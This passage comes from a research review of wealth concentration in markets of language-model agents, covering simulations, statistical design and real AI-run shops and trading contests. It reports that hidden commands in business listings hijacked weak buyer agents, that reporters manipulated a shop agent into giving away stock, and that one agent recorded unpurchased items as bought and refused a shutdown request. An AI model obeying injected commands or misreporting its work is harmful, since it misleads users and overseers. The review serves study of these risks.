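Haiku represented 28 participants in one mixed market, and Opus represented them in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic infers that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out. That may be right, but with only 28 people, the true share who prefer Opus's results could be from about 41% to 78%. If users can't tell, they have little reason to switch to a better agent, and the gap in results could last.

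### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to start with very low offers. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices. They also didn't significantly change the chance of a sale. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more than others, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.78).

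The instructions may still have helped. The p-value for buyers implies that the true effect could be anything from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, a range that includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly bargainers may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) provides better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents arranged the exchanges. Anthropic then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

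The closest thing to an acquisitive tendency in these markets is an instruction to bargain hard, and it mattered less than the agent's ability. Both may matter less than what an agent knows about its user. In Project Swap, participants and their agents each ranked ten books, and an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to agents' incomplete knowledge of their users' preferences rather than to poor trading.

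### Why a better price isn't accumulation

A participant in Project Deal who made ten sales through Opus would have earned $26.80 more than through Haiku. This gain doesn't compound, because the extra money from one sale did nothing to improve the next. If the participant could reinvest everything at an edge of 13% per round, a stake would grow about 3.4-fold in ten rounds, assuming that rivals and prices never adjusted. That assumption can't hold for long, because after 35 rounds a $100 stake would exceed the $6,900 that Anthropic gave the 69 participants in total.

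Project Deal had only one round, and participants bought things to keep, not to resell. The gains went to people, and the agents owned nothing after trading ended. Nobody could spend their gains on a better agent, because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

In an open market, people could buy better agents, and those who trade more would have more reason to. Suppose that Opus always earns $2.68 more per sale than Haiku and costs $50 more per week. Someone who sells three items a week would earn only about $8 more with Opus, so they wouldn't pay for it, but a business that sells 300 would earn $804 more, so it would. The business would then have a better agent as well as more sales, and could use the profit to expand. This could make holdings very unequal even if all the agents only did what their users asked.

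In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Auctions leave less room for haggling, but agents that bid well can still gain an advantage, as in Market-Bench.

### A hundred customers and 300 businesses

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested agents in a larger, fully simulated market. In its medium-sized version, 100 customer agents look for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 business agents. A customer might want crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, asks businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The agent doesn't know in advance which businesses can meet the request, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

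A purchase gives customer $i$ the utility

$$U = V_i F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $V_i$ is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes every requested item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who pays $11 at a suitable restaurant gains $11. One who pays $9 at a restaurant without live music loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

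Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple programmed rules that were given some of the facts. With an ordinary keyword search, most of the commercial models did better than a rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents were therefore fairly good at choosing from a short list of suitable businesses, but fell further short of the best result when they had to find those businesses themselves.

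When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists lead agents to talk to unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first.

### The first offer usually wins

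The order in which proposals arrived had a large effect on what agents bought. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. By contrast, the order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

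Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for "response speed over quality". GPT-4.1's figures give a ratio of only 4.5 and could come from as few as 15 purchases (with nine first proposals and two third proposals accepted), so the exact ratios are uncertain. If the businesses in the proposal test were identical, as they were in the search-order test, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first offer, and the test shows only that speed matters when offers are equally good. A stronger test would have a better offer arrive last.

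The bias also makes agents' preferences harder to measure. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, counts a model's choices as preferences only if the model passes a check for order effects.

Training may remove the habit. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller agent faced three buyers who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the highest opening bid and never approached the buyer with the largest budget, $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent spent its first three turns quoting each buyer the list price of $34.99, and it eventually got the buyer with the largest budget to offer $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the available gains from trade, compared with 1.5% for the untrained agent. This is only one pair of conversations, but it suggests that the bias isn't the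 fixed limit of language models that Bansal and colleagues thought it might be.

### Concentrated sales without a greedy seller

A bias towards early offers can concentrate sales even if all the sellers behave alike. Suppose ten restaurants offer the same meal at the same price and differ only in how fast they reply, with the same order of speed every day. Each customer's agent asks three restaurants at random and buys from one of them. Over many customers, the sales would be divided as follows:

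| How agents choose | Share of the fastest restaurant | Share of the three slowest | Gini | Number of equal sellers with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random among the three offers | 10% | 30% | 0 | 10 |
| First offer 60%, second 27%, third 13% | 18% | 15% | 0.26 | 8.3 |
| Always the first offer | 30% | 1% | 0.55 | 5.0 |

The middle row uses GPT-4.1's rates from the contractor market. In the bottom row, the Gini coefficient is higher than in Sugarscape's gathering experiment, and the two slowest restaurants sell nothing. Yet none of the restaurants tries to grow, cuts its price or harms a competitor, and the fastest may just have a better internet connection.

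Sales would even out among the restaurants over a year if their order of speed changed at random every day, but the fastest might keep their lead permanently if they could spend their profits on replying even faster. Bansal and colleagues expect an arms race of this kind, but their market couldn't produce one because neither the agents nor the businesses could learn or adapt from earlier sales.

Sellers can also exploit weak buyer agents on purpose. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put false claims or hidden commands in their descriptions, such as an instruction that customer agents must always choose them. With GPT-4o and two small open models, these commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. A very high market share could therefore come from fraud or from a fast connection, and sales figures alone can't distinguish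 the two.

### Songs that are popular because they are popular

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses songs as the products and has no sellers. The experiment adapts Music Lab, a study in which people downloaded unfamiliar music in several separate online markets. Each language-model agent receives an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It sees the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picks four, reads their lyrics and decides which of them to recommend.

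For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues created 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose independently. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song already had. In another eight with strong influence, the list was also sorted by popularity. The table gives the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of recommendations. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering.

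| | Independent | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

Sales were already quite unequal in the independent world, which serves as the null model. In Music Lab, the Gini coefficient was only 0.187 when people chose independently. The agents in each world all ran on the same language model, so they probably had similar tastes despite their different profiles. If so, sales could become concentrated just because many customers use the same language model, even if none of them sees what the others buy.

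Social influence then raised the Gini coefficient by 0.260 or 0.348, compared with 0.153 or 0.311 for people. The increase was smaller for reasoning models than for people, and larger for the other models. These comparisons are rough because the Music Lab participants listened to songs and chose which to download, while the agents read the lyrics of different songs and made recommendations.

Even equally good songs can end up with very different shares of recommendations. Suppose two songs start with one recommendation each, and every new agent recommends one of them with a probability equal to its share so far. After many agents, a song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the more popular song's share averages 75%. The first few choices have a lasting effect because they change the odds for every later agent.

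Early choices also mattered a great deal in the experiment. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, songs' shares among the first 30 agents under strong influence had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among all later agents. The songs' shares under strong influence had a correlation of only 0.118 with their shares in the independent world. For GPT-5, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815.

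In 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds with social influence, people's later choices moved closer to the independent ranking. The language models' choices did not consistently do so, although they might have in a longer experiment. Models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less, so newer models may herd less too, at least on simple tasks like this one.

These Gini coefficients measure inequality in popularity, not wealth. No one pays for a recommendation, so a song's popularity brings in no money to fund advertising or a lower price. If each recommendation were a sale, the same skew would appear in revenue. The sellers' wealth would still depend on their prices and costs, and on whether they could use the revenue to win more customers.

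## Finding the cause of a skewed outcome

Very different economies can end with almost the same Gini coefficient. Sugarscape's gathering experiment and the example of ten identical restaurants both ended slightly above 0.5. Differences in age probably contributed to the first result, and buyers' habit of taking the first offer probably contributed to the second. Someone who saw only the final holdings couldn't tell these causes apart, or rule out the possibility that greedy agents had outdone modest ones.

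### Growing a pattern as an explanation

Epstein (1999) set out the standard of explanation behind much agent-based modelling, with the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." To explain a social pattern, a researcher puts agents with simple rules of their own into an environment, lets them interact with their neighbours, and checks whether the pattern appears. Epstein listed Sugarscape's skewed wealth among the patterns that researchers had already "grown" in this way.

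Several different rules can produce the same pattern, so a program that produces skewed wealth shows a possible cause, which may not be the real one. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an illustration from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. They add that a model which matches only the output can't be trusted to predict the effects of an intervention.

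Epstein accepts most of this. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2023), he writes that failing to grow a pattern means failing to explain it, but growing it only makes a set of rules a candidate explanation. He names skewed wealth as a pattern that many different sets of rules could produce, and calls having several candidates "an embarrassment of riches". Researchers then have to choose between them by collecting data on individuals or running experiments with individuals.

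Epstein also proposes searching for rival explanations systematically. The researcher specifies a target pattern, some basic parts of rules and the permitted ways to combine them, rather than a complete rule. An evolutionary algorithm then builds many rules, runs a simulation with each, and keeps and recombines the rules whose results come closest to the target. He suggested this in a memo of September 1992, a month after another memo that led in part to Sugarscape. The search can find causes that nobody had thought of, but only those that the chosen parts can express, and it doesn't show which one operates in a real economy.

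The objection is more serious for language-model agents. They have no programmed rule to inspect, so the cause of the skew can be unknown even within the simulation. In Sugarscape the rule is known, and the only doubt is whether real people follow anything like it.

### Identical agents with unequal fortunes

The simplest rival to any explanation based on differences between agents is an economy without such differences. De Borba, Anteneodo and Gonçalves (2026), in *Can rising consumption deepen inequality?*, provide a good example, an extension of an employer-and-worker model by Ian Wright. Each of 1,000 agents starts with 2 units of money and no job. The wage is 1 unit a month and the total amount of money never changes. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random and applies five rules:

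1. **Hiring.** If the agent is unemployed, the program picks a possible employer among all agents who aren't employees, with odds proportional to their money. The employer must have enough for one wage.
2. **Spending.** A random agent pays a random part of its money into a common pool, the market.
3. **Revenue.** A random agent with a place in a firm draws a random part of the pool. If it is an employee, its employer gets the money.
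4. **Firing.** If the agent picked at the start is an employer and can't cover its wage bill, it dismisses as many workers as necessary.
5. **Wages.** It pays each remaining worker 1 unit.

Every agent has the same odds of becoming an employer in the first step, so luck decides who gets the first workers. After that, early gains tend to make later gains more likely. An employer with nine workers collects revenue whenever the program picks any of ten agents, while an employer with one worker collects for only two. The larger employer also pays more in wages, but if its money grows, it becomes more likely to attract the next worker. In earlier work on the model, de Borba and colleagues found that the population splits into two classes, with a Pareto tail at the top.

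The agents in this economy don't differ in ability, greed or patience, and none has a strategy. A head start doesn't explain the result either. The researchers gave 4 extra units each to the poorest fifth of agents in one test and to the richest fifth in another, raising the average from 2 to 2.8 each time. Both economies settled into the same distribution as one in which every agent had started with 2.8.

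The answer to the question in the paper's title is less general. When agents spent more often, the Gini and the HHI rose and workers' share of total income fell. But wages are fixed in that version, so extra spending can only increase employers' revenue, much as extra tourist money stayed with businesses in the simulated Pokhara town. De Borba and colleagues also built a version in which workers bargain over pay. Wealth inequality was lowest when workers asked for raises of up to about 5%, and it rose with larger demands because unemployment increased. They didn't vary spending in that version, so the effect in the title may depend on fixed wages.

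### What a null model can rule out

An economy of identical agents can serve as a null model, which shows how much skew appears without the suspected cause, in this case differences between the agents. Suppose the richest tenth of a mixed group of AI agents holds 40% of the wealth. If the richest tenth usually holds between 35% and 45% when the same economy is run with identical agents, the result is no evidence that the differences mattered.

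The null model should use the same language model as the experiment, rather than agents that choose at random. Random choices would not reproduce any skew caused by shared tastes, which probably explain some of the skew in the independent version of the song experiment.

The identity of the winners is often more informative than the amount of skew. Ten identical agents produce a winner in every run, but it should be a different one each time. If starting places are shuffled between runs, the chance that the same agent comes first in five runs out of five is

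$$10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}$$

An agent that does this almost certainly has some lasting advantage, which could be skill, an acquisitive tendency, a better strategy or just fewer formatting errors. To find out which, the researcher has to change one and hold the others constant.

### Crossing disposition with reinvestment

The causes that matter most here are the agents' disposition and an economy that lets gains compound. A crossed design tests both by running every combination of neutral or acquisitive agents with reinvestment off or on. The percentages below are invented for illustration. They show the average share of wealth held by the richest tenth of agents, who would hold 10% if wealth were divided equally.

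| Invented top-tenth shares | Reinvestment off | Reinvestment on | Effect of reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agents | 15% | 40% | +25 points |
| Acquisitive agents | 18% | 55% | +37 points |
| Effect of disposition | +3 points | +15 points | |

The acquisitive disposition adds 3 points in one economy and 15 in the other, while reinvestment adds 25 even when all the agents are neutral. The whole difference between the top left and bottom right cells is

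$$55 - 15 = 3 + 25 + 12$$

where 3 points come from disposition alone, 25 from reinvestment alone and 12 appear only when both are present. These 12 points are the interaction, and it makes no sense to credit them to either cause.

A researcher who ran only the bottom right cell would see greedy agents and a top share of 55%, and might well conclude that greed concentrates wealth, even though neutral agents would have reached 40% in these numbers. A researcher who tested only the economy without reinvestment would find an effect of 3 points and might conclude that disposition hardly matters. Averaging this with the 15-point effect under reinvestment gives 9 points, which is wrong for both economies.

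The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If the bottom right cell were 48%, an acquisitive disposition would add 3 points to the top share without reinvestment and 8 with it, but would multiply the share by 1.2 in both cases. Researchers should therefore publish all four averages.

Carrying out the design takes some care:

- To turn reinvestment off, the harness can move each round's profit into an account that counts as wealth but can't pay for bids, stock or tools. Agents should still see the balance, so that the only change is what they can do with the money.
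- Both kinds of agent need the same task, with a known cost. The neutral prompt asks for the task to be done, and the acquisitive one also asks for as many resources as possible. The researcher should try several wordings of each, since one added sentence may have changed how often GPT-4o attacked.
- The researcher has to check that the acquisitive agents really try to gather more than the task requires. If they don't, a difference of zero only means that the prompt failed.
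- Agents should start with equal endowments, and runs should be long enough for gains to compound.

The table describes populations in which all agents have the same disposition, so it can't show whether acquisitive agents get richer than neutral ones. Testing that requires a mixed population. If a random tenth of the agents are acquisitive and the disposition makes no difference, they will hold 10% of the wealth on average. Matched replacement, as in CEO Arena, would show how much of any gain came from the other agents.

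### Counting runs instead of agents

A run with 100 agents produces only one top-tenth share, so for this outcome the sample size is obviously the number of runs. The mistake is easier to make with an outcome such as average wealth, because each agent has its own value. But agents in one run trade with each other, face the same prices and suffer the same shocks. If $m$ agents in a run have a correlation of $r$ with each other, they carry as much information as

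$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent agents. With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 9. Three such runs contain 300 agents but the information of about 28, and anyone who treats them as 300 will report far too small a margin of error.

Estimates from few runs are also unreliable. Suppose the top-tenth share in each cell of the invented example varies between runs with a standard deviation $s$ of 8 points, also an invented figure. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. With $n$ runs per cell, it is $s\sqrt{2/n}$ for a difference between two cells and $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. The last column gives the number of runs per cell needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

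| Effect | True size | Standard error, 3 runs per cell | Standard error, 30 runs per cell | Runs needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition, reinvestment off | 3 | 6.5 | 2.1 | about 110 |
| Disposition, reinvestment on | 15 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 6 |
| Reinvestment, neutral agents | 25 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Interaction | 12 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 15 |

Three runs, the number in CoffeeBench's main comparison, would usually be enough to find the effect of reinvestment but far too few to measure the 3-point effect of disposition. About a third of the time, the estimate would have the wrong sign, suggesting that acquisitive agents make wealth more equal. An estimate would have to be around 18 points, about six times the true effect, to count as significant. If researchers publish mainly significant results, small experiments will therefore make disposition look much more important than it is.

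Using the same seeds in all four cells removes some of the luck from the comparison. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many runs as it would with independent seeds. The gain is probably smaller with language models, whose replies can differ even when the seed is the same.

One very long run can sometimes replace many short ones. De Borba and colleagues used a single run of 1,000 simulated years for each distribution, and their error bars show how much the Gini varied between years, not between runs. That is reasonable if the effects of past events fade, and their test with extra money suggests that they do. A single long run would be a bad choice for the song experiment, where early recommendations could determine which songs stayed popular. Adding a thousand agents to the same run would mostly reproduce the effects of those early recommendations.

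### The validation critique

In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour with interacting language-model agents. They found that most relied on a single run, which they compared to drawing conclusions from one case study. They also found that none tested whether the result survived changes to the settings (sensitivity analysis), which is needed to judge the result's reliability.

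Their main complaint is about validation, the check that a model is accurate enough for its purpose. Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some used a language model to judge behaviour that a language model had also written. Studies that used real data often compared the wrong thing. For example, a study meant to test a social network's algorithm might show that the simulated posts read like human posts, which is weak evidence of how users react to the algorithm. Similarly, household agents could talk convincingly about money in a simulated economy whose distribution of wealth was meaningless.

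The journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), is somewhat milder. It finds that about half of the studies made some objective comparison to outside evidence, and it says good validation isn't impossible. As a minimum standard, it proposes that studies test the mechanism or outcome the model is about, use human data or experimental benchmarks fixed in advance, and report several runs. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

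Cost is one reason for the small number of runs, but it may be a weaker reason than it seems. Larooij and Törnberg give an example of 100 agents that each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, with 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per interaction. At the June 2025 prices of OpenAI's cheapest model, one run costs about $5. Fifteen runs in each cell of the crossed design would then cost $300, and 110 runs per cell would cost about $2,200. Real prompts are usually much longer than 100 tokens and better models cost far more, so the total could easily be a hundred times higher. Even then, a researcher could look for the large effects with a cheap model and repeat only the important comparisons with an expensive one.

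Several later projects have tried to meet the critique. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran 30 independent simulations of a technology forum, each covering 30 days, and compared them with the real forum. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how a particular user will respond to a post. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adopts a statistical framework for simulations with a fixed end, which normally counts each complete run as one observation. Zhao and colleagues offer a checklist that separates reproducing a pattern from having a plausible mechanism for it. These projects improve the methods, but the two on social media validate posts and reactions, not resource holdings.

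The critique also applies only partly to simulated markets of AI agents. Larooij and Törnberg considered only models of human behaviour and left out studies of how well agents complete tasks. In CEO Arena, the language model doesn't represent a human manager, so it doesn't matter whether it behaves like one. The demands for repeated runs and sensitivity analysis still apply in full. So does the demand to test the right outcome, because a simulated market could produce realistic prices but an unrealistic distribution of wealth.

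### Have the models read the answer?

The text used to train language models probably includes papers on economics and simulation, so an agent might reproduce a published result instead of responding to its situation. Researchers call this data leakage or contamination. The best-documented dispute about it concerns a game that doesn't involve wealth.

In an experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, pairs of agents repeatedly picked a symbol from a list. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same one and lost 50 if they didn't. The population converged on one symbol, although each agent had only the history of its own games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a match as the best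 move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might be reproducing descriptions of such games in their training data, and that the experiment couldn't distinguish this from a convention that had emerged from the agents' interactions.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that recognising the game explains very little, because knowing that players will agree doesn't tell an agent which symbol to choose. Models asked whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population always answered one opponent, so the agents were apparently not following a known script for populations. Small groups of agents that stuck to another symbol could also overturn an established convention, though a model following the textbook would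 have kept to it.

The reply is convincing about which symbol wins and how conventions change, but less so about agreement itself, since models that know to repeat a successful choice could agree more easily. Barrie and Törnberg showed that the models knew about the game, but did not show that they used this knowledge while playing.

There is very little direct evidence that models reproduce economic results. The clearest is a footnote in the reply about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that in informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The tests weren't systematic, and a model's explanation of its own choice may be invented afterwards. The footnote is a good reason to be careful with famous games, but it isn't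 evidence about wealth.

A wealth distribution would also be harder for an agent to copy than a move. An agent that recognises Sugarscape may be able to predict a final Gini coefficient near 0.5, but it controls only its own next step, not the holdings of the other 249 agents. It is more likely to recall a strategy, such as undercutting a rival or emptying a shared pool before others do. The crossed design partly controls for this, because a habit that is equally strong in all four cells cancels out when the cells are compared. It doesn't cancel out if the word "acquisitive" itself makes the model imitate a fictional tycoon.

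Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game is enough, since models can recognise its structure, and they suggest inventing a new one. An easier test is to keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that the usual behaviour loses money. In Borah's commons game, for example, cutting the taker's earnings per dollar from 1/3 to 1/5 would make taking an extra dollar a loss, even in a single round. If a quiz showed that an agent understood the new payoff, and it still emptied the pool, it would probably be following the story in its training data.

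## Carrying a result from simulation to deployment

A crossed experiment can show that reinvestment, disposition or both concentrated the wealth in a simulated market. Agents with real budgets would end up in the same place only if their situation shares the features that produced the result. Four of these matter most:

1. The agent keeps what it earns, or at least decides what happens to it.
2. It can reinvest without anyone's approval.
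3. Few new competitors enter its market.
4. It operates long enough for its gains to compound.

The simulated markets of language-model firms build in every condition that favors resource accumulation except a long horizon. In Market-Bench and CEO Arena, for example, firms could spend their earnings on growth without anyone's approval, and no new firms could enter the market.

A small advantage needs far more time than these markets allow. Suppose 100 agents start equal and reinvest everything, with 99 growing by 1% a week and one by 2%. The faster agent holds half of all the wealth after

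$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.02/1.01)} \approx 466 \text{ weeks,}$$

or about nine years. If it grew by 6% a week, it would need 95 weeks. CoffeeBench runs for 90 days.

### A shop in an office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a partnership with Andon Labs first reported in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the prompt, which told the model that it was "the owner of a vending machine", that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. According to The Decoder, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and prices, while Andon Labs handled the stock.

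The December report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and added machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic is the only detailed source for these finances, and its report doesn't give the total profit or how the two companies split the proceeds.

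The prompt called Claudius the "owner", but it could not make payments and had to check with a human before every purchase. Anthropic also gave it a CEO, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Cash rejected over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash's management. An approval step does little to restrain an agent if the approver is a copy of the same model.

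The better results are hard to credit to the newer models alone, because the tools, prompts and customer behavior changed too. Employees had spent months talking Claudius into discounts, and Anthropic notes that they had begun to tire of it. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers, they manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

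Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, made the most recent claim about the office machine. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he doesn't think humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and his company promotes the idea of AI-run businesses.

### A store with a lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an agent called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to turn a profit while spending less than $100,000. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and helped with permits. Andon Labs employs and pays the staff Luna hired.

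Accounts differ on how much freedom Luna has. Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin*, which draws on Andon Labs' blog, reports that Luna needs no approval for its decisions. Moneywise quotes Petersson as saying that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but adds that his staff still approve significant purchases.

Reports of the losses differ too. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reports that the store had lost $62,000 after four months. About a month later, an SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot wrote that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, a loss of $40,000. The two reports may count different costs, or one may have confused the amount lost with the amount left. Either way, the store has lost a large part of its capital, and SFGate adds that its revenue is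 far below the cost of Luna's tokens.

Luna has been a lenient manager. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna dismissed one worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

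These agents seem to behave very differently from the simulated sellers that fixed prices and undercut their partners. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made its shopkeepers act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, and because the simulated sellers mostly dealt with other agents, while Claudius and Luna dealt with people who asked for favours. But it suggests that ruthless behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a business with human customers and staff.

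### Six accounts on a crypto exchange

Alpha Arena, a trading contest run by the research company Nof1, is the real-money test closest to a simulated market. In its first season, six models each received $10,000 to trade on the exchange Hyperliquid with "zero human intervention", according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models could immediately stake their gains on the next trade. Nof1's founder told ForkLog that they had a limited set of assets and a narrow range of actions.

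The contest ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at 63%. By ForkLog's figures, the Gini coefficient rose from 0 to 0.24 in 16 days, or 0.28 after correction for a group of six, and the top two models ended with 54% of the money. But the six models lost a combined $17,702, almost 30% of their starting money. Most of the inequality came from losses, which a chart of shares would not have shown.

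The lead didn't last either. *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (ForkLog, 2025) reports the founder's announcement that Grok 4.20 won a second contest about a month later, with an average gain of 12% over four competitions. The news site Aigazine, a weaker source, gives balances of $5,953 for Qwen3 Max and $5,940 for DeepSeek, so the two earlier winners had lost about 40%. The set-ups differed, and two contests of about two weeks each can't establish much about skill, but they do show that one short run is a poor guide to lasting position.

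### What the agents controlled

In all three cases a company supplied the money or the premises, and the company would presumably have kept any profit.

| | Operator | What the agent could spend | Result | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Nothing without checking with a human | A loss in the first phase, few losing weeks in the second | Purchases, deliveries, restocking, rescues from bad deals |
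| Andon Market | Andon Labs | $100,000, with approval for significant purchases | A loss of $40,000 to $62,000 | Lease, permits, employment, reminders |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Nof1 | $10,000 per model, on trades only | A combined loss of $17,702 | None, according to Nof1 |

Only Alpha Arena let agents reinvest without approval, and it lasted just over two weeks in a market open to any trader. Andon Market has the longest planned run, since Andon Labs intends to continue for the full three years of the lease. Rent for that period comes to $270,000, so the store can't stay open that long on its original budget without sales or more money from its owner. Project Vend came closest to steady profits and also gave its agent the least control over money.

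None of these cases combines all four conditions. The agents' failure to accumulate is therefore weak evidence that a profitable agent with its own budget, a protected market and several years would fail too. For the same reason, none of them confirms the concentration seen in simulations. (Project Deal also moved real goods and money, but for the agents' users.)

Petersson told Lichtenberg that his agents do best with a single task. When about 25 journalists sent requests at once to Vendo, Andon Labs' procurement agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. A business can't grow much if its manager can't keep up with more customers. Vendo also refused when one of the journalists asked it to shut itself down and give control back to a human. It may have been refusing orders from people who weren't in charge rather than holding on to its position,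 since it had also rejected a forged letter of authorisation.

### Counting agents or counting owners

Suppose 100 agents each hold 1% of the wealth in a market. Counted by agent, the HHI is $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$. Now suppose that 60 of the agents work for one company and the other 40 have separate owners. Counted by owner, it is

$$0.60^2 + 40 \times 0.01^2 = 0.364$$

| | Counted by agent | Counted by owner |
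|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | 100 | 41 |
| Largest share | 1% | 60% |
| Gini | 0 | 0.58 |
| HHI | 0.01 | 0.364 |
| Number of equal holders with the same HHI | 100 | 2.7 |

Only the unit of counting has changed. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If one agent manages 100 equal accounts for 100 separate clients, the HHI is 1 when calculated by agent and 0.01 by client.

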